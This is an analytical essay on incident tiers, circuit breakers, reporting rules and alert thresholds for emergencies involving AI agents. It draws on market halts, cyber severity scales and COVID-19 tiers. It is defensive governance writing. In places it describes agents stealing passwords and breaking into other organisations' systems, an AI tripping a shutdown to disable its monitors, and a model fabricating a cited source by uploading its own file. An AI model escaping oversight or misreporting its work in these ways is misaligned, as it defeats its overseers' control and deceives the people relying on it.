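| 1988 | Falls of 250 and 400 points, then 12% and 19% | No halts |
| 1997 | Falls of 350 and 550 points | Both tripped on 27 October 1997, at about 4.5% and 7% |
| 1998 | Falls of 10%, 20% and 30% | The 2010 flash crash did not reach the first trigger |
| 2012 | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | The first trigger tripped four times in March 2020 |

In 1997 the exchanges measured falls in points, so as share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The market had fallen by as much as 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and regulators concluded that the limit was far too low. A limit of 50 misbehaving agents would have the same flaw if a company went from running 1,000 agents to a million.

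On 6 May 2010 the thresholds for halting trading were too high. The SEC and CFTC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* reports that major indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% trigger. Even a slightly larger fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m., when the rules no longer allowed a 10% halt.

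A much smaller breaker did trip at 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic device at a futures exchange paused trading for five seconds in the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. Prices steadied when trading resumed, according to the official report as quoted by Drum (2010). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause helped by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. A committee could not have met, decided and acted in five seconds.

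Under current rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply at or after 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% halt was triggered on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th, it was triggered one second after the market opened.

More than 9,000 stocks stopped trading promptly each time. CME did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff halted futures by hand about a minute later, after about 4,400 more contracts had traded. A minute is very quick for people, and they managed it because the New York Stock Exchange had opened a conference call with the other exchanges and regulators before prices reached the limit. AI companies could likewise assemble their responders at a low tier, so that moving to a higher tier takes only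 a short conversation.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own halts at the start of 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. On the first trading day, 4 January, the market fell to the 7% limit seven minutes after reopening from the first halt, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). On 7 January it reached the limit one minute after reopening, DW reported. Trading in Shanghai ended at 9:58 a.m. that day, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). The market had been open for about 13 minutes, excluding the 15-minute halt.

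The regulator suspended the system that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman said the halts were not the main reason for the slump, but their "negative effect" had "outweighed" the positive one. Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank, reported that the regulator also thought the halts had amplified the market's swings.

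Chen and colleagues explain why this can happen. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares cannot sell them during a halt, even if the news gets worse. As a halt approaches, such investors sell early, and others will buy only at a lower price. The selling pushes the market towards the limit, which is known as the magnet effect. Price records from before a breaker existed don't include this selling, so they will make a tight limit look safer than it is.

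There is some evidence for the effect in the United States. In E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market neared a halt, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. But markets are usually turbulent after a large fall, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the limit caused the turbulence.

The exchanges see less of a problem. WFE, their trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and trading firms, points out that the index kept falling after each halt but never reached the 13% limit, as it might have if the limit attracted it. Both groups have reasons to defend the system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose immediately after trading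 resumed, but that the halts helped steady the market overall. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts.

The magnet effect therefore seems most dangerous when a mild limit is just below a drastic one. China's limits were two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. The first two US limits are now six points apart, and both pause trading only briefly.

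Customers of an AI company might behave like those investors. If the company suspended all agents once their total activity passed a limit, customers who expected this would rush to start their tasks, raising activity further. The company could instead base the suspension on a signal that ordinary customers don't affect, such as unauthorised connections. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly suggests basing market halts on volatility instead of price to reduce the rush to sell.

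### Ways to save time, and their costs

Giving responders permission for a measure before an emergency (pre-authorisation) removes most of the decision time. Suppose detection takes 10 minutes and disconnecting a cluster takes 5. An incident that starts on 10 systems and doubles every 5 minutes would reach 80 systems before a pre-authorised measure stopped it. If responders had to wait four hours for approval, the measure would come too late to help.

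The drawback is that whoever gives permission in advance cannot know the circumstances in which it will be used. An order to disconnect any cluster on which an agent gains administrator control might disconnect one that a hospital relies on. Exempting that cluster protects the hospital but leaves the agent a place to keep running. The exemption should therefore come with a narrower measure, such as blocking the agent's outside connections while the hospital's service continues.

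Officials also need permission to skip tiers. Suppose tiers begin at 10, 100 and 1,000 affected systems, and the number doubles every 5 minutes. The incident will pass from one tier to the next in about 17 minutes. If officials take 30 minutes to declare the first tier, they will be responding to 10 affected systems when there are already 640. They should choose the tier that the incident will have reached by the time the measure takes effect. If their forecast is wrong, they could impose a drastic measure when a milder one would have been enough, so an official who skips a tier should have to review the choice within an hour or so.

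A third approach is to let an automatic device act first and have a person review the result. Market halts end after 15 minutes because traders mainly need time to think, but an AI system should stay stopped until someone has checked it, because waiting doesn't fix a problem like stolen passwords. This requires a qualified reviewer on duty at all hours. Otherwise, a false trip at 3 a.m. will keep the system stopped until morning.

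Restarting needs practice too. US exchanges test their trading halts four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test, they discovered they had different plans for reopening the day after a full closure.

Responders may also lose contact with the systems they are trying to stop. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless infrastructure under human control keeps renewing their authorisation, with the check built into the hardware. A company could do the same with agents by letting their permissions expire every ten minutes, but an ordinary network fault would then stop them too. During the Google outage of June 2025, any agents that renewed their permissions through the failed service would have shut down. Stopping can also be dangerous for a machine partway through a delicate job, so some systems need a limited safe mode.

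Developers can also slow the incident down. Gruetzemacher's measures for individual organisations include limits on how fast AI systems may make decisions. A cap on how quickly agents can start other agents or contact new machines would lengthen the doubling time. If the doubling time rose from 5 minutes to 30, responders in the earlier example would have 3.3 hours instead of 33 minutes. The cap would also slow legitimate work every day, not only in emergencies. It is probably still worthwhile for agents with access to outside networks, where a fast failure could do the most harm.

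### False trips and deliberate ones

An automatic device that checks often can produce many false trips even if each check is reliable. If a device checks a computing cluster every minute and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tripping by mistake each time, it will do so about five times a year, and a company with 200 such clusters will have about a thousand false trips a year. Requiring two bad readings in a row would prevent nearly all of them if the errors were independent. But a faulty sensor often repeats its error, so the second reading should come from a different sensor. The extra minute would let an incident that doubles every 5 minutes grow by about 15%.

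A false trip can also start the emergency the device was meant to prevent. In a hypothetical example from the equipment maker Basler, a relay treats a heavily loaded power line as faulty and disconnects it. This isolates part of the grid without enough generation, and automatic load shedding may then be the only way to save it. An AI breaker might similarly treat a surge of legitimate security work as an attack and stop the agents defending the network.

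Someone could also trip a breaker on purpose. An attacker who wanted to shut down a hospital's AI service might find it easier to fake signs of a rogue agent than to break into the hospital. An AI system trying to escape oversight could provoke a shutdown that disables its monitors. If agents stop by default when they lose contact, an attacker could also stop them by blocking the signal that renews their permissions.

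The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group kept an index of 500 companies as the trigger for US market halts because a temporary imbalance of orders could distort the price of a single traded product and trip the halt by mistake. It also wanted a separate organisation to calculate the index as a backup. An AI breaker could likewise require agreement between two signals that one intruder would struggle to fake together, such as the developer's logs and the cloud provider's network records. But an intruder could then stop the breaker from tripping by suppressing either signal. One signal should therefore be enough to disconnect a single cluster, but responders should have both before they stop a service across many customers.

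## Can developers, cloud providers and governments share one set of tiers?

An automatic breaker that compares a developer's logs with a cloud provider's network records requires the two companies to cooperate before an incident. In most incidents, each company and any government involved would grade the event on its own scale, using its own evidence.

### One incident, four grades

Suppose a Californian developer is testing 2,000 agents on machines it rents from a cloud provider. On Monday morning, some of the agents use a stolen password to log in to the systems of a company that books hospital appointments in a small European country, and copy the records of 40,000 patients. The grades below are fictional, but each is based on what that kind of organisation would normally measure.

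| Observer | What it sees on Monday | What its scale measures | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30 agents using a password nobody gave them | Whether agents keep to their limits | Second highest of five |
| Cloud provider | One customer's machines contacting seven outside organisations | Interruptions to its own service | None |
| European government | 40,000 stolen records and an unknown intruder | Harm to residents | Second highest of four |
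| US government | A short voluntary report from the developer | Harm to the United States | Second lowest of six |

All four grades are reasonable, yet the incident continues. The developer stops the 30 agents it has caught but doesn't know that others have the same password. The cloud provider's records would show the others, but the provider doesn't treat heavy traffic from a customer as an emergency. The European government looks for a criminal gang. US officials file away the developer's report because it mentions no American victim.

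### The US scale for cyber incidents

American agencies faced a similar problem with cyberattacks, and since 2016 they have used a common scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. They grade each incident by its effect on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

| Level | Colour and label | Effect on those interests | What it activates |
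|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | Nothing at national level |
| 1 | Green, low | Unlikely | Nothing at national level |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Possible | National response plan |
| 3 | Orange, high | Demonstrable effect likely | Counts as "significant"; agencies can form a joint coordination group |
| 4 | Red, severe | Significant effect likely | As at Level 3 |
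| 5 | Black, emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives | As at Level 3 |

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan applies from Level 2. CISA published a draft update of the 2016 version in December 2024 and took comments until 15 January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Under the draft, CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and FBI lead the investigation, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. A private company normally keeps its own services running without federal help. CISA describes the plan as a flexible structure, not a step-by-step manual. A level therefore establishes who should work together, but not which machines to disconnect.

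The schema has a clear advantage for AI emergencies because agencies can agree on a level before they know who or what caused the damage. But it would miss some of the most important warnings. For example, an incident in which AI agents took over a developer's research cluster but harmed nobody outside it could stay at Level 0 or 1.

IST's AI scale also uses the same numbers, colours and labels as the cyber schema, but with different criteria. "Level 3, orange, high" can mean a pattern of misbehaviour that has hurt nobody on IST's scale, while on the cyber schema it means that demonstrable harm to the country is likely. An official who received only the label might easily apply the wrong criteria.

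Organisations that use the same scoring method can still give the same incident different scores. The federal cybersecurity centre NCCIC published a tool that scores incidents on categories such as functional impact. Its *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* recommends that organisations adjust the options and values to their own needs, and adds that NCCIC's own settings differ from the example. Such adjustments are sensible for a company ranking its own incidents, but they make its scores of little use to other companies.

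### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require reports but set no alert levels. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's reporting deadlines come from a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Reportable event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
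| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | As above | 5 days |
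| EU code | Death | As above | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | As above | 15 days |

The full EU list is less of an escalation ladder than its two shortest deadlines suggest, because a developer has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. This may be reasonable, since a breach can keep spreading, and investigators need time to establish that a model contributed to a death. California sets its shortest deadline for danger to life, so a company that ranked incidents by reporting deadline would get a different order in each place.

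The definitions also differ. If someone steals model weights and no one is hurt, the EU code sets a five-day reporting deadline, but SB 53 sets none.

In the hospital-booking case, the developer might have no duty to report under any of these AI rules. Nobody has been hurt physically, New York's law is not yet in force, and the EU Act largely exempts testing before release. SB 53 might apply if the agents had also deceived the developer to get around its controls. The booking company knows least about the cause, but EU data protection law would require it to report the stolen records within 72 hours.

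A pending US federal rule may eventually add another deadline by requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November, more than a year after the legal deadline for finishing it. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

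### A proposal for notice within 24 hours

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This would be a structured set of claims, with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's own case would count as an incident, even if nobody had been harmed. The developer would notify a US government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

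After a report, the agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the system, and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega models these steps on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where regulators also look at near-misses.

Under this definition, an event can be reportable before it causes damage, but the definition would be hard to use as a shared standard. Developers that made different claims would have to report different events, and a company that made few claims would rarely have to report anything. Ortega also limits his proposal to publicly released systems, although he notes that developers could write such cases for internal use. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, so covering internal use would matter more than the original scheme.

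### The Medicare delay

OpenAI told Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. The figure comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The figure does not separate the time OpenAI took to discover the breach from the time it took to report it.

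Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so if OpenAI had found the breach on day 83, it could have met even a 24-hour deadline. Another case in the article suggests that slow discovery is common. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A rule that only shortens the time between discovery and reporting would have done little for the police.

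The AI rules above also probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports they require go to authorities in California, New York and the EU. Ortega's would go to an agency in Washington, which would then have to decide whether to pass them on. An organisation whose systems have been open to an intruder benefits more from a prompt call from the company running the agents than from a correct grade in a foreign regulator's files.

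### Common practice in 2026

NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The opening presentation, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. The hospital-booking case doesn't fit neatly into either category. The booking company would report an ordinary cyberattack, with the AI system as the attacker, while the developer would report a malfunction.

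Participants discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part of the guide for cybersecurity incidents and perhaps a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

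In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, sometimes before it has finished investigating them. It disclosed six cases alongside the framework. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. Researchers report cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to look further, according to The Indian Express. The decision now rests on the judgement of a few people at the company, but OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

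Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an incident caused by AI required harm. Five months later, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident without that requirement. The agencies say severity may depend on what the AI agents did and how much they affected internal or external systems. The agencies also ask operators to notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. If OpenAI had followed that practice promptly, Australia would probably have heard about the breach much sooner, though only once OpenAI knew about it.

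None of these efforts sets shared tiers, and the agencies have left common severity scores for future work. The Mitiga co-founder also objects that the guidance is written for organisations that train or test agents, while victims usually do neither. If an attacker tricked an agent into stealing passwords, the theft would fall outside the definition of a control incident, but the victim would have to change the same passwords either way.

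### Three ways to connect the scales

A single scale would suit some of these groups poorly, though it would be the easiest to announce. The US schema comes close to one for federal agencies, but they serve one country and can measure harm to the same population. A theft affecting 40,000 patients would affect one in 125 people in a country of 5 million but fewer than one in 8,000 Americans, so the two governments would be right to react differently. A scale based on national harm would be even less useful to developers and cloud providers, because they need to act before such harm occurs.

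The second design keeps the separate scales and publishes a table for converting between them. A table can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both measure temperature, but AI scales often measure different things. Suppose agents take over a developer's internal cluster but harm nobody, and in a second incident an agent correctly follows a mistaken instruction and disables a region's ambulance dispatch. The first incident ranks higher on the developer's scale, which measures disobedience, and the second ranks higher on the government's scale, which measures harm. No table that matches one level to another can preserve both rankings. A conversion table could still help with similar scales, such as those of two developers.

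In the third design, organisations share triggers but keep their own tiers. They agree on a short list of observable events and promise to tell the others affected when one occurs. The list might begin like this:

- An agent has entered another organisation's system without permission.
- An agent has used a password or key that nobody gave it.
- The operator cannot find or stop every agent involved.
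- Model weights have left the machines where they belong.

Cybersecurity already has a shared vocabulary of this kind. CISA's revised reporting form, announced on 9 November 2026, describes intruders' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Two defenders can agree that an intruder used a stolen password even if they disagree about how severe the incident was.

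In the hospital-booking case, the second trigger would apply on Monday morning. The developer would notify the booking company and the cloud provider, and the cloud provider would search its records and find the other six organisations. The European government would learn that it was dealing with a runaway test. Each organisation could then choose its own tier based on much better evidence.

The number of notices seems manageable. The Mitiga co-founder counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks the true number is above 80. He says about half reached an outside party. If that share holds for both counts, outsiders would have received one to three notices a week. Better monitoring would find more incidents, and a trigger that covered every near-miss could produce far more notices than anyone could read.

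With local tiers, one company may stop its agents while another that receives the same notice carries on. Governments will sometimes need to act together, so it makes sense to add one common decision about whether an incident needs a joint response. The three outcomes that Gomez and colleagues propose would be a reasonable starting point. Many countries would also need someone to receive the notice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

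### What companies can tell each other

Cloud providers can stop machines they don't fully understand, which puts them in an awkward position. Amazon Web Services, like its competitors, secures the infrastructure and leaves customers to secure what runs on it. In an abstract for the May workshop, printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the company's Robert Saul described the choices responders face, such as killing an agent mid-task, restoring an earlier version of a model, or cutting off a database that other systems depend on. The customer usually knows which of these is safe.

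Switching off one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services. Workshop participants wanted responders to be able to withdraw an agent's permissions, and contracts to cover incident notices and suppliers' duties. A cloud contract could list the shared triggers and allow the provider to block outside connections when one occurs, even if it can't reach the customer. Without that clause, the provider might be sued for blocking connections, but the incident could grow while it waits for the customer to respond.

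Developers are reluctant to share more than they must, because transcripts can reveal training methods and customers' data, and some of the largest cloud providers also build competing models. National Law Review notes that the October guidance does not address legal privilege, and suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to keep findings protected. That could delay a warning. The first notice should therefore contain only what the recipient needs to protect itself, such as the time of the intrusion, the accounts the agents used and a telephone number. US law can also shield some information that companies voluntarily give CISA from public disclosure.

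Competition law is a problem mainly when developers agree to take the same measures. If leading developers agreed to all stop training at a certain tier, a regulator or a customer could call it a cartel restricting supply. An agreement to exchange warnings, with each company deciding alone what to do next, carries much less risk. Developers that want a binding joint pause would need a government to order it or the law to permit it.

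### Models outside any provider's reach

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download and can't keep track of the copies. The third trigger above would therefore apply to every open-weight model from the day of its release, which would make it useless for those models.

The other triggers still work if they apply to whoever runs the copy. A university whose agent breaks into a neighbour's network can report it and stop the agent. The developer can publish a warning, and cloud providers can check whether their customers are running the same version. Nobody can make a criminal do any of this with a copy on his own machines, so responders would have to warn likely victims and repair the flaws the copy exploits.

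### A warning between rivals

A Chinese grade based partly on business losses would mean little to an American official used to the cyber schema. The AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 would work better if each country described events in its messages and let the recipient grade them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended that the United States discuss best practices for real-time AI incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

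The channel would be most useful if an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, or the reverse. Until somebody explained what had happened, the victim's government would see an intrusion from a rival's machines. An 84-day delay would be far more dangerous between those two countries than it was between the United States and Australia.

A state could also use a story about a runaway test to cover deliberate spying, so the recipient would have good reason to doubt the message. The message would be more believable if it included times, addresses and account names that the victim could check against its own records, though these would also reveal something about the developer's weaknesses. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and no federal law yet clearly requires an American developer to report that its agents have escaped.

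## How can thresholds avoid both paralysis and overreaction?

An organisation that receives a warning has to decide how likely an emergency must be before it acts. Weather forecasters approach this choice with the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces the rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a measure costs *C* whether or not the emergency happens, and prevents a loss of *L* if it does. If the probability of the emergency is *p*, the measure prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If spending $10,000 on salting the roads would prevent $100,000 of accidents on an icy night, a town should salt them whenever the chance of ice is above 10%.

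On a ladder, each tier has to justify its extra cost over the tier below. If the lower tier costs *C*₁ and prevents a loss of *L*₁, and the higher one costs *C*₂ and prevents *L*₂, officials should move up when:

*p* > (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*L*₂ − *L*₁)

In a hypothetical AI emergency that would do $100 billion of damage if nobody acted, the developer could limit how customers use the model, suspend it, or shut down everything that depends on it.

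| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | $10 million | 20% | $10 million | $20 billion | 0.05% |
| Suspension | $200 million | 60% | $190 million | $40 billion | About 0.5% |
| Shutdown | $2 billion | 95% | $1.8 billion | $35 billion | About 5% |

Comparing shutdown only with doing nothing would be misleading, because suspension can be the better option. At a probability of 3%, suspension and the damage it fails to prevent cost $1.4 billion on average, compared with $2.15 billion for shutdown. Shutdown is still better than doing nothing at any probability above 2.1%, because it prevents $95 billion of damage for $2 billion.

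The calculation can also show that a tier is useless. If suspension prevented only 22% of the loss, it would not be worth its extra cost compared with limits until the probability reached 9.5%. Shutdown would already be the better choice from about 2.7%, so the developer should drop suspension from the ladder or make it more effective.

### Irreversible losses and uncertain probabilities

Officials may reasonably treat irreversible damage as worse than its dollar value suggests. If they counted the $100 billion loss as ten times as bad because it was irreversible, all three thresholds would fall tenfold, to about 0.005%, 0.05% and 0.5%. Forecasters already use lower thresholds for worse events. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives an example in which a warning requires a 50% probability for a moderate event, 25% for a severe one and 20% for an extreme one.

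Where to set a threshold depends heavily on which losses officials count. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) shows that giving more weight to a collapse produces a stricter threshold and more false alarms, while giving more weight to traffic delays does the reverse. Anyone who sets an AI threshold should therefore publish the assumed loss with it, so that critics can see which number they disagree with. The assumed loss has to be finite, because an infinite loss would justify a shutdown at any probability above zero, and the probability is never quite zero.

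Protective measures can do permanent harm too, as the deaths of evacuated patients at Fukushima showed, and officials should count that harm among a measure's drawbacks. If two measures have equal drawbacks and protect equally well, the reversible one is better because officials can change their minds.

The probability is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) points out that the simple rule assumes a perfectly calibrated forecast, in which events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. There have been too few AI emergencies to check whether forecasts of them are calibrated. If a team's estimates were typically three times too high, it should wait for an estimate of about 15%, not 5%, before ordering a shutdown.

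According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining estimates, a wrong probability matters only when it leads to a different action. Often the action is the same. In the AI example, one expert might estimate 0.6% and another 4%, but both should recommend suspension.

Uncertainty can also justify acting when the best guess is below the threshold. Suppose a team thinks the probability is 1% but sees a one in ten chance that it has misread the incident and the true figure is 50%. The average is 5.9%, which is above the shutdown threshold. But finding out which figure is right before any damage occurs would save about $1.3 billion on average compared with shutting down immediately. The team should therefore suspend the model and investigate, provided it is likely to find out in time.

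### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Thresholds this low would produce many false alarms. If a company suspended a model every time the probability reached 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 suspensions would prove unnecessary. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop responding to warnings. Studies of this "cry-wolf effect" have produced conflicting results.

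In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter used data from 1986 onwards to compare places where different shares of warnings had been false. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where that share was higher, even after the economists allowed for the tornadoes' strength and the length of the warning. But casualties are only indirect evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, because they don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

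Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people, usually within a month of one of 17 weather events, and compared what they said they had done with their county's false-alarm record. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that if a county's false-alarm share were ten percentage points higher, the proportion of people protecting themselves would fall from, say, 60% to about 55%. Only 11% of the sample responded, though. The reason for the effect is also unclear, because most people thought false alarms were rare in their area, and their beliefs about false alarms did not predict what they did.

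A larger study found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average participant lived in a county where nearly 90% of warnings had been false, and an effect would be hard to detect among counties so alike.

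Experiments can establish causes more clearly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants use advice from a decision aid to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, one group received 56 recommendations to salt, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms, and another received 45, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms. The first group trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues add that lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

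People can also tire of alarms that are real. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used mobile phone data to study how people responded to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. They sought shelter quickly at first but responded less as the war went on. The response to alerts may have prevented as many as 45% of casualties in the first months, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

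Alarms take up people's time even when everyone obeys them. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. US forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing a warning. This reduces false alarms, but forecasters now miss more tornadoes and give less notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

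Together, the studies suggest a real but fairly small cry-wolf effect. The cost-loss rule can include it as an extra cost of each false alarm. If a needless suspension made customers less cooperative, and this added $100 million to the cost of later emergencies, the threshold for suspension would rise from about 0.5% to 0.7%.

False alarms matter most for measures that depend on people believing the warning. A developer can block an agent's network access whether or not its customers take the threat seriously. A message asking thousands of companies to change their passwords works only if they read it and act, so it needs stronger evidence. An automatic block works without persuading the on-call engineers, but they may switch it off after enough false trips.

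### England's COVID-19 tiers

In autumn 2020 England had the opposite problem, with graded measures that were too weak for the danger. On 14 October the government introduced three tiers of local restrictions. It added a fourth in December as a more transmissible variant spread in the south-east.

Two teams estimated how much the tiers reduced *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1.

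| Tier | Name | Main restrictions | Fall in *R*: Davies and colleagues | Fall in *R*: Laydon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | Groups of no more than six; pubs close at 10 p.m. | No estimate | Negligible |
| 2 | High | No indoor mixing between households | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | Very high | Many pubs and restaurants close as well | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | Stay at Home | Similar to the November lockdown | 22% for that lockdown | No estimate |

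*Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Laydon, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) estimated that *R* averaged 1.3 across 310 local areas just before the tiers began. Stopping growth from that level requires cutting *R* by 23%. On the paper's estimates, Tier 3 was barely enough to do this in an average area, and Tier 2 would have left *R* at about 1.2. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* (Davies, Barnard and colleagues, 2021) estimated a smaller effect for Tier 3. On its figures, an area that began at 1.3 would still have had an *R* of nearly 1.2 under that tier.

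Davies and colleagues used phone data and surveys of how many people each person met. Laydon and colleagues compared *R* between areas and over time, treating places with similar rules since July as if they had already been in a tier. They caution that their results show associations, not causes. The gap between 10% and 23% determines whether the strictest tier could have worked, but the teams agree that the lower tiers did very little.

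Many areas were also in too low a tier. By the start of the national lockdown on 5 November, *R* was below 1 in only 29% of areas. Laydon and colleagues estimate that it would have been below 1 in 93% if every area had been in Tier 3. Davies and colleagues projected 58,500 deaths between October and March with no new restrictions, 48,600 with the tiers alone, and 36,800 with the tiers and a four-week lockdown as strict as Wales's but with schools open. England's actual lockdown reduced *R* by less than they had assumed.

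Most of England returned to tiers in December 2020. *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England* (Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues, 2025) compared Tier 3 areas with a weighted group of similar Tier 2 areas and found 17% fewer hospital admissions in Tier 3. That is a worthwhile benefit, but admissions continued to rise until mid-January, after a third national lockdown had begun. The government had announced Tier 4 on 19 December, according to *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, but its effect is hard to isolate because the lockdown followed so soon.

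Italy used tiers that autumn with much better results. *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities* links the yellow tier to a 13 to 19% fall in *R* in most of its models, the orange tier to a 27 to 38% fall and the red tier to a 36 to 45% fall. By late November, *R* was about 1 in yellow areas and clearly below 1 in orange and red areas. England's problem was therefore weak measures more than the use of tiers.

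An AI developer could test the strength of its own measures in an exercise. If each misbehaving agent gains access to 1.3 new machines an hour, and limits on use only reduce that to 1.2, the incident will keep growing and the developer needs a stronger measure.

### Rules for moving up and down

With only one threshold, small changes in the evidence can switch a measure on and off. Suppose the estimated probability on six successive days is 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2%. A company that suspends its model above 0.5% and restores it below 0.5% would change course four times. If it restored the model only once the estimate fell below 0.25%, it would change course twice, but the model would be suspended for two more days.

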